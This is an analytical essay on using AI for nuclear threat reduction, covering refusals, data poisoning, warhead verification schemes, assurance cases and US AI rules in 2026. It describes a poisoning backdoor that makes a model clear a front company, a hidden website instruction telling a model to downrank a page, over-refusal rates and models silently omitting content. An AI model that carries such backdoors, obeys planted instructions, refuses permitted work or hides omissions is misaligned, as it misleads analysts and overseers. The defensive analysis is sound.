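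Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear bomb "security theater". She argues that a language model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier to protect.

One reply is that Morland had no access to secrets either, so a model might likewise assemble something sensitive from public facts. This is a gap in Khlaaf's argument, but it does not show that Claude could do what Morland did. NNSA's red teamers presumably have a good idea of what Claude could do, but their findings are secret, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the dispute. Another reply is that someone who asks for help with a bomb may deserve attention even if the help would be useless. That is a reasonable case for monitoring, though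 weaker than Anthropic's, and it has to be weighed against the harm of flagging innocent users.

Neither side of this dispute addresses whether Claude is fit for threat reduction. The red teamers wanted to know whether the model would give dangerous information, so a badly wrong answer about weapons would have reassured them. The same answer would be a failure for an analyst trying to recognise a weapons programme. If Khlaaf is right that Claude has learned no nuclear secrets, that lowers the risk of misuse but also makes the model less useful to an agency that hopes to use it on classified problems.

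The method may still be useful for testing threat reduction systems. Cleared analysts could write an unclassified list of features that make a purchase of industrial equipment suspicious. The supplier could turn the list into several hundred artificial trade records, and the analysts could check the labels. Both sides could then see the test. But the records would lack any features too secret to list, and those may matter most in real cases.

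### Refusals

Safeguards designed for the public can obstruct authorised users. A proliferation analyst routinely asks about weapons development and would repeatedly set off a filter for that topic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it is hard for a supplier to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. On a classified network, however, the agency already knows who its users are.

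The best figures on refusals come from tests with military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Rates of outright refusal were as high as 98.2 per cent, and rates of softer deflection ranged from 0 to 21.3 per cent.

High refusal rates are not inevitable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) measured how often models refused questions that were valid under military doctrine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control status, apparently because of the terminology. Neither benchmark covers proliferation analysis, so a laboratory would have to measure refusals on its own analysts' questions.

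Some suppliers now offer special versions of their models for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and says they went through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models. It gives no refusal rates, and a version trained to refuse less needs its own tests.

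A quiet refusal is more dangerous than an open one, because an analyst who asks for a summary of an inspection report may not notice that the model has left out the paragraph on weapon components. Testers can check for this by adding such paragraphs to ordinary reports and counting how many the summaries omit.

Removing a model's refusals also removes a barrier against insiders, because the model could then give more help to an employee who wants to steal a design. The agency would then depend on controls outside the model, which it needs for AI agents anyway.

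### Tampering and dependence on suppliers

Someone who can add documents to a model's training data can try to teach it a hidden exception, an attack called data poisoning. Suppose a front company buys parts for a secret weapons programme. Its backers plant many documents that connect its name with harmless trade, and the model learns to rate any record mentioning the company as innocent while behaving normally on all others. If the name appears in 1 of every 10,000 records, a random test of 1,000 records has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Even then, testers would see one wrong answer and might dismiss it.

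The main assurance against poisoning is a record of where the training data came from and who could change them. Commercial suppliers rarely provide one, so an agency needs a check that works without it. The agency could run every trade record through the model twice, once with the names masked, and send an analyst any record for which the two results differ greatly. It would not need to know which name the attacker had chosen, but the check would miss an exception that depended on something else, such as a phrase or a date format.

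The weapons laboratories have a version of this problem with the model they are training together. They average their model weights but never exchange documents, so poisoned data at Sandia could affect the model at Los Alamos and Livermore, whose staff could not inspect those data.

An attacker could instead alter the finished model on its way from the supplier to the classified computer, which is easier to guard against. The supplier calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight in the file, and signs it cryptographically. The laboratory recalculates the hash each time it loads the model. A match shows that the laboratory has the file the supplier sent, but not that the supplier's own copy was sound. The laboratory also needs to protect the model's standing instructions, its document collection and the software that runs it, because changing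 any of these can change the answers. If the laboratory's engineers shrink the model, they have to record a new hash.

Foreign developers may train their models to favour certain views or avoid certain topics. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese companies, publish the weights of some of their models, so a laboratory can run them without any connection to the developer. This keeps the analysts' questions private but does not remove the effects of the developer's training. *ARMOR 2025* lists political sensitivity as one of the causes of unreliable refusals. When testers change the country's name in a site report to look for bias, they should include the developer's own country. If the model consistently judges that country more leniently, the agency should not use it to assess that country or its partners.

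American models are also foreign to nearly every IAEA member. A state accused of diverting plutonium could reasonably ask who trained the software behind the accusation, which is another reason to base the case on measurements alone.

Supplier access creates risks even when the supplier is loyal and competent. Its engineers may need access to repair the system, but if they saw a week of users' questions about one shipping company, they could tell whom the government suspects. The usual precautions are to let only cleared staff do the work, keep the logs under the agency's control and block automatic reporting to the supplier. The supplier's cleared employees can also help with testing, since they are among the few people with access to both the supplier's information and the agency's. However, they would be judging their employer's product, which is one reason for independent review.

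A supplier that hosts a model can also change it without telling users. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly but fail on entirely different questions. The score is unchanged, but 100 answers have gone from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. Analysts who had learned where the old version was weak would now check answers that the new version gets right, and could miss its errors. An agency's contract can require notice of any change to the model. Before accepting an update, the agency can repeat a fixed set of tests and compare the results question by question, and it can keep the old version in case the new one does worse. Running a frozen copy on a classified network prevents unexpected changes, but it also leaves the agency without the supplier's later fixes.

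The supplier may also stop providing the model. In 2026, an emergency US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for every user worldwide to be sure of complying, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A copy installed inside a government network would be less exposed to such an order, but an international inspectorate using a hosted American model could lose access overnight. The best assurance is for analysts to practise doing the work without the model, which also keeps them able to check its answers.

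Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the same system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests. This was partly because the results came from the company's internal testing frameworks. An agency that relies on such figures depends on the supplier's word, but it can at least run its own tests on the copy it intends to use.

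### Two rival states and one device

Arms control treaties have mostly counted warheads indirectly, by counting the missiles and bombers that carry them. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser expect future treaties to limit the total number of weapons. Inspectors may then need to confirm that an object is a warhead and not a dummy, though the host state will not let them measure it freely.

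One established approach, an attribute system, checks whether an object has certain properties, such as enough highly enriched uranium. The other, a template system, compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Either can use an information barrier, a sealed device that takes secret measurements and shows only "yes" or "no".

The host state fears that the inspection device will leak its secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or memory. The inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show "yes" when it measures a dummy. Each side would like to take the device apart after using it, but the host can't let the inspectors do that if the device has stored secret measurements. The state that builds the device knows more about it than anyone else, so its rival trusts that state least.

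Zero-knowledge protocols, which come from cryptography, offer a possible solution. They let one party prove a claim without revealing anything else. The usual illustration is a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door at the far side. A man claims to know the password that opens it. He enters by the left or right branch while a woman waits outside, and she then tells him which branch to come back through. If he doesn't know the password, he can obey only if he happened to enter by that branch, so he has a 1 in 2 chance of fooling her. After 16 rounds his chance is 1 in 65,536, and she still knows nothing about the password.

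In 2014, Alexander Glaser and two colleagues proposed a similar method for warheads. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes them as saying that, with this method, "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden". The inspectors send neutrons through the object and use bubble detectors to count those that emerge. These detectors contain no electronics and form visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a "negative" of the genuine warhead.

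Suppose the genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles to one detector and 450 to another. The host preloads them with 700 and 550, so that a matching object brings both to 1,000. The inspectors see the same total on both detectors and learn nothing about the design. A dummy that added only 250 bubbles to the first detector would leave it at 950. The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to match the dummy, but the inspectors can choose at random which detectors to use on the dummy and which on the accepted template. Detectors preloaded for the dummy would then give the wrong total on the template.

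This method still depends on the template. Inspectors have to be sure that the template is a real warhead, and they can use it to verify only warheads of the same design. The host also has to worry about secrets leaking from the template.

### The China Institute of Atomic Energy's scheme

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing propose replacing the template with a neural network. The network would judge whether an object of any design contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

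In the simulated set-up, a neutron source causes fission in the object, and the resulting neutrons pass through a polyethylene board to a grid of 1,024 bubble detectors. The board is 10 centimetres thick and has 400 holes, 60 per cent of them plugged with polyethylene rods. Without the board, the detector readings show the object's round outline. The rods scramble this image by scattering the neutrons. The host keeps the arrangement of the rods secret.

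The researchers used a standard physics program to simulate these readings for genuine warheads and fakes, starting from a simplified warhead model that American and Soviet scientists published in 1990. In one fake they reduced the uranium's enrichment from about 96 to 49 per cent, and in another they removed a third of the uranium. They labelled each set of readings 1 for genuine or 0 for fake and added it to the training data.

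For a real inspection, the host would declare its material, and the two states would run the simulations, train the network and seal the program together. The inspectors would pick a numbered set of rods and detectors at random. The host would arrange the rods, the inspectors would switch on the neutron source, and the program would produce a result from the detector counts. The two sides would then repeat the check with new arrangements. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reports the institute's claim that repetition reduces the chance of deception to nearly zero.

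That claim holds only if each check gives a fake an independent chance of failing. A fake that passes with half of the rod arrangements would pass 16 independent checks once in 65,536 attempts, as in the tunnel. But a host could look for a fake that exploits a lasting weakness in the network. A fake that passed with 99 per cent of the arrangements would pass all 16 checks about 85 per cent of the time. Repetition also makes false accusations more likely. A network that wrongly rejected a genuine warhead in 1 per cent of checks would reject it at least once in 16 checks about 15 per cent of the time.

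Repeated checks may also weaken the secrecy. Unlike the woman outside the tunnel, who learns nothing however many rounds she watches, the inspectors in this scheme handle the detector readings. If they averaged the readings from many random rod arrangements, the distortions would tend to cancel out and the outline might reappear. The total count could also help them estimate how much uranium the warhead contains. Lyu and colleagues show that individual arrangements hide the outline, but they do not measure what an inspector could learn from many.

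The scheme also accepts loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment as a genuine warhead. The researchers count this as a success because it shows that the network does not depend on the secret design. This might be good enough for a treaty that limits fissile material, but it is a serious weakness for one that limits warheads, because a host could hand over a box of uranium and keep the weapon.

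Lyu and colleagues report no accuracy figures and no physical experiment. Their method covers uranium but not plutonium, and the two fakes they describe are crude. They do not show whether the network would notice if a host had removed 5 per cent of the uranium instead of a third. They also withhold the details of the other warhead designs and the loose material used to check the network, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the work. The headline of The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) is more confident than the article, which reports that the project has cleared only its first step. The project still needs military approval and the agreement of other states.

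The neural network also brings back the mutual suspicion that the bubble detectors were meant to avoid. Lyu and colleagues criticise information barriers for relying on electronics that could contain a back door, but the last step of their own scheme relies on a computer program. A host that influenced the training data could train the program to accept a particular fake, just as a front company could train a trade model to ignore its name. If the inspectors examined all the training data to rule this out, they might learn about the host's designs.

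The two sides could first test the scheme on non-weapon uranium objects whose mass and enrichment they both already know. They could measure the objects through the board, count the network's errors, and ask a separate team to reconstruct the objects' shapes from the readings. Another team could try to build a fake that passes every time.

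## How a decision to deploy could be justified

Even if the neural network judged every uranium object correctly in those trials and detected every fake, the two states would still have to decide whether to rely on it in a real inspection, where the objects are warheads and the host may have spent years preparing a fake. Someone has to argue that good results on the test objects justify relying on the network for untested ones, and that the remaining chance of error is tolerable. In several industries, engineers write this argument in an assurance case so that people who did not build the system can check it for flaws.

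### Assurance cases

An assurance case starts with a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Narrower claims support it, and each needs evidence and an argument that the evidence is enough. For a radiation portal, one such claim might be that it detects at least 95 per cent of plutonium sources above a certain mass in cars moving at walking pace. The evidence might be 60 test runs without a miss, and the argument would have to explain why those runs resemble real traffic.

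Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. One defeater for the portal is that the source was unshielded in all 60 runs. The engineers can run new tests, narrow the claim to unshielded plutonium, or leave the doubt open and tell the official who approves the portal.

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Safety cases were used early on in British nuclear regulation. Under the UK's Safety Assessment Principles for nuclear plants, a safety case lets the people responsible for a plant show that they understand its risks (Bloomfield, 2026, *Understanding*).

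Writing a safety case does not guarantee that understanding. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They were looking to support a conclusion they already held, much as American analysts were with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

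Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It requires anyone writing a case to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Their *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) considers how far such methods can work for AI. Conventional assurance of a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of how it behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is infeasible for machine learning. They therefore prefer designs in which simpler components guard the AI, so that less depends on it.

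A guard for an AI agent could be an account that can open only one folder. Guarding against a wrong answer is harder, since no simple program can detect when a model has overlooked an important shipping record. That part of the argument has to rely on tests and on people who check the model's work.

Language models can now also write the assurance cases. Bloomfield worries that this will produce coherent documents that nobody understands. People often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He proposes that everyone with a role in the decision write a statement of what they understand, for others to challenge. He says the method is still in progress, but an agency could try a simple version now by asking the approving official to explain, without notes, how the system might miss a threat.

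Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out arguments that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example because it is unable to or because the controls around it are strong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. An analyst needs a broader case, because a model that could never cause a catastrophe might still be useless for finding a secret weapons programme.

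### An illustration: sorting open-source reports

The office, figures and thresholds in this example are invented. Each day, a nonproliferation office receives 1,000 public reports, including trade news, tender notices and scientific papers. About 30 are relevant, meaning an analyst would want to have read them. The analysts have time to read 150, which they choose by keyword search. The office wants a language model to choose the 150 instead.

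The main claim is that this version of the model, in this office, will choose reports better than the keyword search, without revealing what the office is looking for or influencing its conclusions in any other way. The model may rank reports and mark the passage that makes each one relevant. It may not delete a report, score a company or country, say whether a site is a weapons facility, or write summaries for readers outside the office. Analysts may not cite a report's rank as evidence. Five subclaims support the main claim:

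| Subclaim | Evidence | Who checks it | What suspends approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daily 150 contain at least 95 per cent of relevant reports, and more than keyword search finds | Both methods run on 20 days of past reports, which analysts have labelled without seeing either ranking | Analysts from another office | 8 or more misses in a monthly check with 100 planted reports |
| Outsiders cannot easily control the ranking through what they publish | A red team rewrites relevant reports to make the model rank them low | Security specialists from another laboratory | Anyone finds a cheap trick that works repeatedly |
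| The model can only read incoming reports and write a ranking | Inspection of its permissions, and a test in which it tries to reach other files | The agency's cyber security staff | Any access to other files, or any message sent outside |
| Analysts judge each report on its contents | A trial that deliberately puts some reports in the wrong place | Researchers who study human error | Analysts' verdicts follow the false ranks, or a finished assessment cites a rank |
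| The office would notice a decline and could work without the model | Planted reports, random samples, and a practice week with keyword search only | An outside reviewer | A skipped check, or a change to the model that nobody approved |

The 20 days contain 20,000 reports, of which about 600 are relevant. At a minute each, labelling them all takes more than 330 hours. Suppose the model's daily selections omit 20 of the 600 and keyword search omits 60. The model's miss rate is then 3.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 4.8 per cent, so it just meets its target. The office can gather this much evidence because relevant reports are common, unlike secret weapons programmes.

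One defeater is that the analysts who labelled the reports may share a blind spot. If they all wrongly think a certain alloy has no use in centrifuges, they will label reports about it irrelevant, and the model will score well for ignoring them. The office could ask specialists from another agency to label a sample independently. If the doubt remains, the case should record it.

The second subclaim matters because the model reads text that strangers wrote. A front company could hide an instruction on its website for any language model to treat the page as unimportant. Human readers would never see it, and an ordinary test on past reports might not include a similar case.

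Monitoring the model by reading a random sample of the reports that analysts do not read can reveal new kinds of mistake, but it would be slow to show that the model had declined. If the model misses 1 relevant report a day among 850 of these reports, reading a random 20 daily would turn up a missed report about once every 42 working days. If the model missed three times as many, the interval would still be about 14 working days.

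The office could get a faster warning by planting five reworded old reports a day, all known to be relevant, and having software remove them before the analysts see the list. That gives 100 test cases in a month of 20 working days. If the miss rate rose from 3.3 to 10 per cent, the office would suspend the model under the rule of eight misses in about 79 per cent of months. If the rate stayed at 3.3 per cent, it would suspend the model by mistake in about 2 per cent of months.

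The number of subclaims also affects how sure the office can be overall. If it were 95 per cent sure of each of the five and the doubts were independent, it would be only 77 per cent sure of them all. In practice the doubts overlap, so that figure is only illustrative, but it shows why Bloomfield warns that simply adding claims weakens an overall judgment. The head of the office, who will answer for a missed report, should make the decision rather than the developer. The approval could expire after six months unless the head renews it.

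### The same model behind an accusation

Suppose a government now wants to accuse a state of hiding an enrichment plant, and to cite as evidence the reports the model ranked highest. The model and its scores have not changed, but only the subclaim about the model's access to files still holds.

The ranking test measured whether analysts would want to read a report, not whether the report was true or the state guilty. Too few known cases exist to measure that. The ranking also selects only evidence that suggests guilt. Suppose an innocent state with a large nuclear power industry is the subject of 10,000 harmless reports a year, and 1 per cent of them look suspicious. The model would collect those 100, and a minister who read only them would not see the other 9,900.

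The subclaim about outsiders fails because the red team tried only to hide relevant reports. A rival of the accused state might publish false reports to frame it, and an accusation would give the rival a much stronger reason to try. The evidence on human judgment also fails, because the trial involved analysts who could open and judge every source, not ministers or foreign diplomats.

Monitoring does not justify deployment because a government cannot undo the effects of an accusation, even if the office stops using the faulty ranking the next day. The office may have no reliable sign of a mistake until inspectors have searched the site, and the state may not let them in.

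A government could still use a report that the model found, once analysts had verified it and checked the low-ranked reports for contrary evidence. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. People at each step need evidence they can assess without knowing how the model ranked it.

### Deploying in stages

Even a good assurance case would rest on guesses about how people will use the sorting tool. The office can replace some of these guesses with evidence by increasing the model's influence gradually.

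The office would start by testing the model on past reports, preferably ones published after the model's training ended, because its training data may otherwise include how events turned out. It would then run the model alongside the keyword search for perhaps eight weeks, without showing analysts the ranking. This would test the model on current reports, with their broken formatting and unfamiliar topics, without letting its mistakes affect anyone's work. Analysts would not read reports that neither method selected, so the office would also have to check a sample of those.

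Next, half the analysts would use the ranking for three months while the others kept to keyword search. This comparison would show whether the model helps analysts, which the earlier stages cannot do. If it helped, the whole office could adopt it under the monthly checks. The office should write down the conditions for moving to each stage before it sees any results, or it may lower them to suit the results.

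Limited use is valuable because it can reveal failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

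Each new version of the model should return to parallel running or an earlier stage. Suppliers may release versions faster than an office can test them. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An office that needs eight weeks for parallel running would have to skip some versions.

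Staged deployment would be less useful for a detector of secret weapons programmes, because an agency would learn almost nothing from three uneventful months about the programmes the detector misses.

### The Pacific Northwest checklists

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025, PNNL-38436) provides six checklists for nuclear sites that want to use AI against insider threats. This Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, sponsored by NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, is some of the most practical public guidance in the field. It quotes an earlier finding that virtually all nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known involved insiders.

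Each checklist covers seven principles drawn from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: accountability, fairness, privacy, security, explainability, safety and performance. For each principle, it describes a risk and an organisational process to manage it. The performance entries come closest to requiring evidence that a system works.

| System | What it does | Performance check |
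|---|---|---|
| Identity and document verification | Matches faces and records; looks for forged documents | Measure accuracy and both kinds of error before purchase and in use, across groups of people and types of document |
| Trustworthiness | Scores personnel or flags concerns in their records | Test periodically on cases with known outcomes |
| Behaviour observation | Looks for unusual movements or computer activity | Adjust the alarm threshold in the light of experience |
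| Impairment detection | Looks for signs of fatigue, alcohol or drugs | Test in different lighting, conditions and times of day |
| Access control and patrolling | Checks identities, scans items and patrols with robots | Test in different weather and with simulated failures |
| Nuclear material accounting and control | Looks for unusual transactions in material records | Test with diversions of different sizes, methods and durations |

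Baweja and colleagues argue that AI should support human decisions and should never be used to predict who will become an insider threat. There are too few known cases to predict from, and an innocent person can lose their job over a false alarm. They mention a machine-learning system that detected anomalies in a simulated research reactor with 99 per cent accuracy, but add that even a highly accurate system can fail when real threats are so rare.

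Baweja and colleagues see some promise in trustworthiness systems, which score applicants on how likely they are to be of concern, because lenders use similar scores. Such a score is hard to distinguish from a prediction, so this view fits poorly with the ban on prediction. Baweja and colleagues also call performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle. That judgment seems a better guide than the comparison with lending, since a lender soon learns which borrowers repay, but a nuclear site almost never learns which employees would have stolen plutonium.

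The checklists are useful for finding gaps in an assurance case, but they cannot replace one because they set no pass marks. A site could run one easy diversion scenario and tick the performance box for material accounting. In an assurance case, the site would have to state how much material the system can detect, how soon and how often, and explain why the chosen scenarios cover what a real thief might do.

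The material accounting chapter also has an editing mistake. Its list of key takeaways repeats the one for access control, including advice on backup authentication and changing environmental conditions, so a manager who read only that list would miss the points about diversion. The full checklist is much better because it includes instructions to keep traditional accounting methods running alongside the AI and to practise with both.

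### Rules and guidance in late 2026

Which US rules apply depends largely on whether a system handles classified information. The main rules for ordinary federal systems are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, the memorandum treats an AI use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or other significant effect on interests such as a person's access to employment.

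Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess and monitor its effects, train staff, provide fail-safes, and offer appeals and a way for users to give feedback. They had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some were still working on the requirements after the deadline. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

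An unclassified system that scored guards' trustworthiness would probably be high-impact because it would affect their jobs, but the report-sorting tool probably would not be. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that even software for screening job applicants is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes the guidance as an attempt to encourage wider use. Requiring independent review is sensible, but agencies would find it hard to verify, because an official who opens the record after reading the software's assessment may still be following that assessment, as the experiments on automation bias suggest.

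M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law puts intelligence systems and systems that hold classified national security information in that category, so the exemption presumably applies to the models on Los Alamos's classified network and to NNSA's new classified cloud.

A separate directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, covers those systems. Its recipients include the Secretary of Energy, whose department includes NNSA. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and updates the rules on oversight, testing and risk management, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026). It also revokes some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right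 and Leaves Unresolved*.

Opinions differ on how much protection remains. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), names assurance and accountability as two of the directive's four pillars and expects them to become contract requirements. If the firm is right, the evidence a supplier has to provide will largely depend on those contracts, which may be secret for nuclear work.

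Outsiders also have few ways to check compliance. The Energy Department listed 340 uses of AI in the federal inventory for 2025, but the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's guidance did not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

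Other recent measures are voluntary. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the administration encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a promise to "self-police". A company audit could reveal careless development but would not show how well the company's model sorts an analyst's reports.

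No public US rule seems to set an error rate for AI in nuclear threat reduction or to require an assurance case for it. International guidance is also fairly general. Pacific Northwest's checklists build on the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats*, which separates measures that make an insider attack less likely from those that detect and respond to one. The guide offers states advice on security programmes as a whole, so a site has to work out where AI fits.

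The IAEA also uses machine learning to create artificial accounting records, which it gives to outside researchers so they can develop evaluation methods without seeing any state's real accounts. Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States have worked together on what AI in nuclear applications would need. Baweja and colleagues present this as early work towards standards.

### The dispute over thresholds

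An assurance case needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about who should set it. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers and AI safety organisations have begun to set it themselves. They say these groups use terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming" in weaker senses than safety engineers do, and justify lower standards by pointing to an arms race with China. Khlaaf and West want AI in defence and other safety-critical systems to meet established risk thresholds.

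Khlaaf and West model their approach on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis in the nuclear age. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West point out that the United States maintained strict nuclear standards during an actual arms race.

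Supporters of faster adoption answer that strict standards would block useful tools. Government Executive reports a growing view in the White House that security agencies are moving too slowly while AI improves and China catches up. OPM's chief information officer has similarly complained that agencies have been too cautious in hiring.

The objection is partly right, as the invented office shows. The sorting model fails on 1 relevant report in 30, so it would never meet a threshold of 1 failure in 10,000. But the keyword search it would replace fails on 1 in 10, so applying the same threshold to both would leave the office with no way to choose what to read.

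However, established safety engineering does not require this. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which Khlaaf and West cite, takes into account how severe a failure would be as well as how likely it is. Under that approach, a tool that only sets the order in which an analyst reads material could be approved with a modest error rate, but the same tool could not be used to support an accusation. The objection is therefore strong against a single strict threshold for every use, but much weaker against thresholds that become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious.

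Deciding what the thresholds should measure is harder. Starr could count deaths, but nobody can calculate how many deaths per year result from a 3 per cent chance of overlooking a relevant trade notice. Agencies will have to set limits on errors in each task and explain why those limits are tolerable. This involves judgment, which is a good reason to follow Khlaaf and West on who decides. Legislators or accountable officials could set the limits for broad classes of task before any supplier offers a product.

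Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Comparing a sorting tool with the existing method can show whether the tool helps, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

AI companies have begun to accept part of the case for stricter assurance. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines call for training that does not reward cheating, barriers that stop a model from escaping its test environment, and live monitoring that can pause a run. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to keep records of the models' actions that nobody can alter.

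OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside users. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

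That arrangement still leaves the company judging its own product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. It could bring more consistency, but Khlaaf and West's complaint would also apply if the companies set the thresholds. An agency could ask a supplier for its full safety case and give it to cleared reviewers who work for neither the supplier nor the project. They could use it to judge whether the model is likely to exceed its limits, but they would need the agency's own tests to find out how many relevant reports the model misses.
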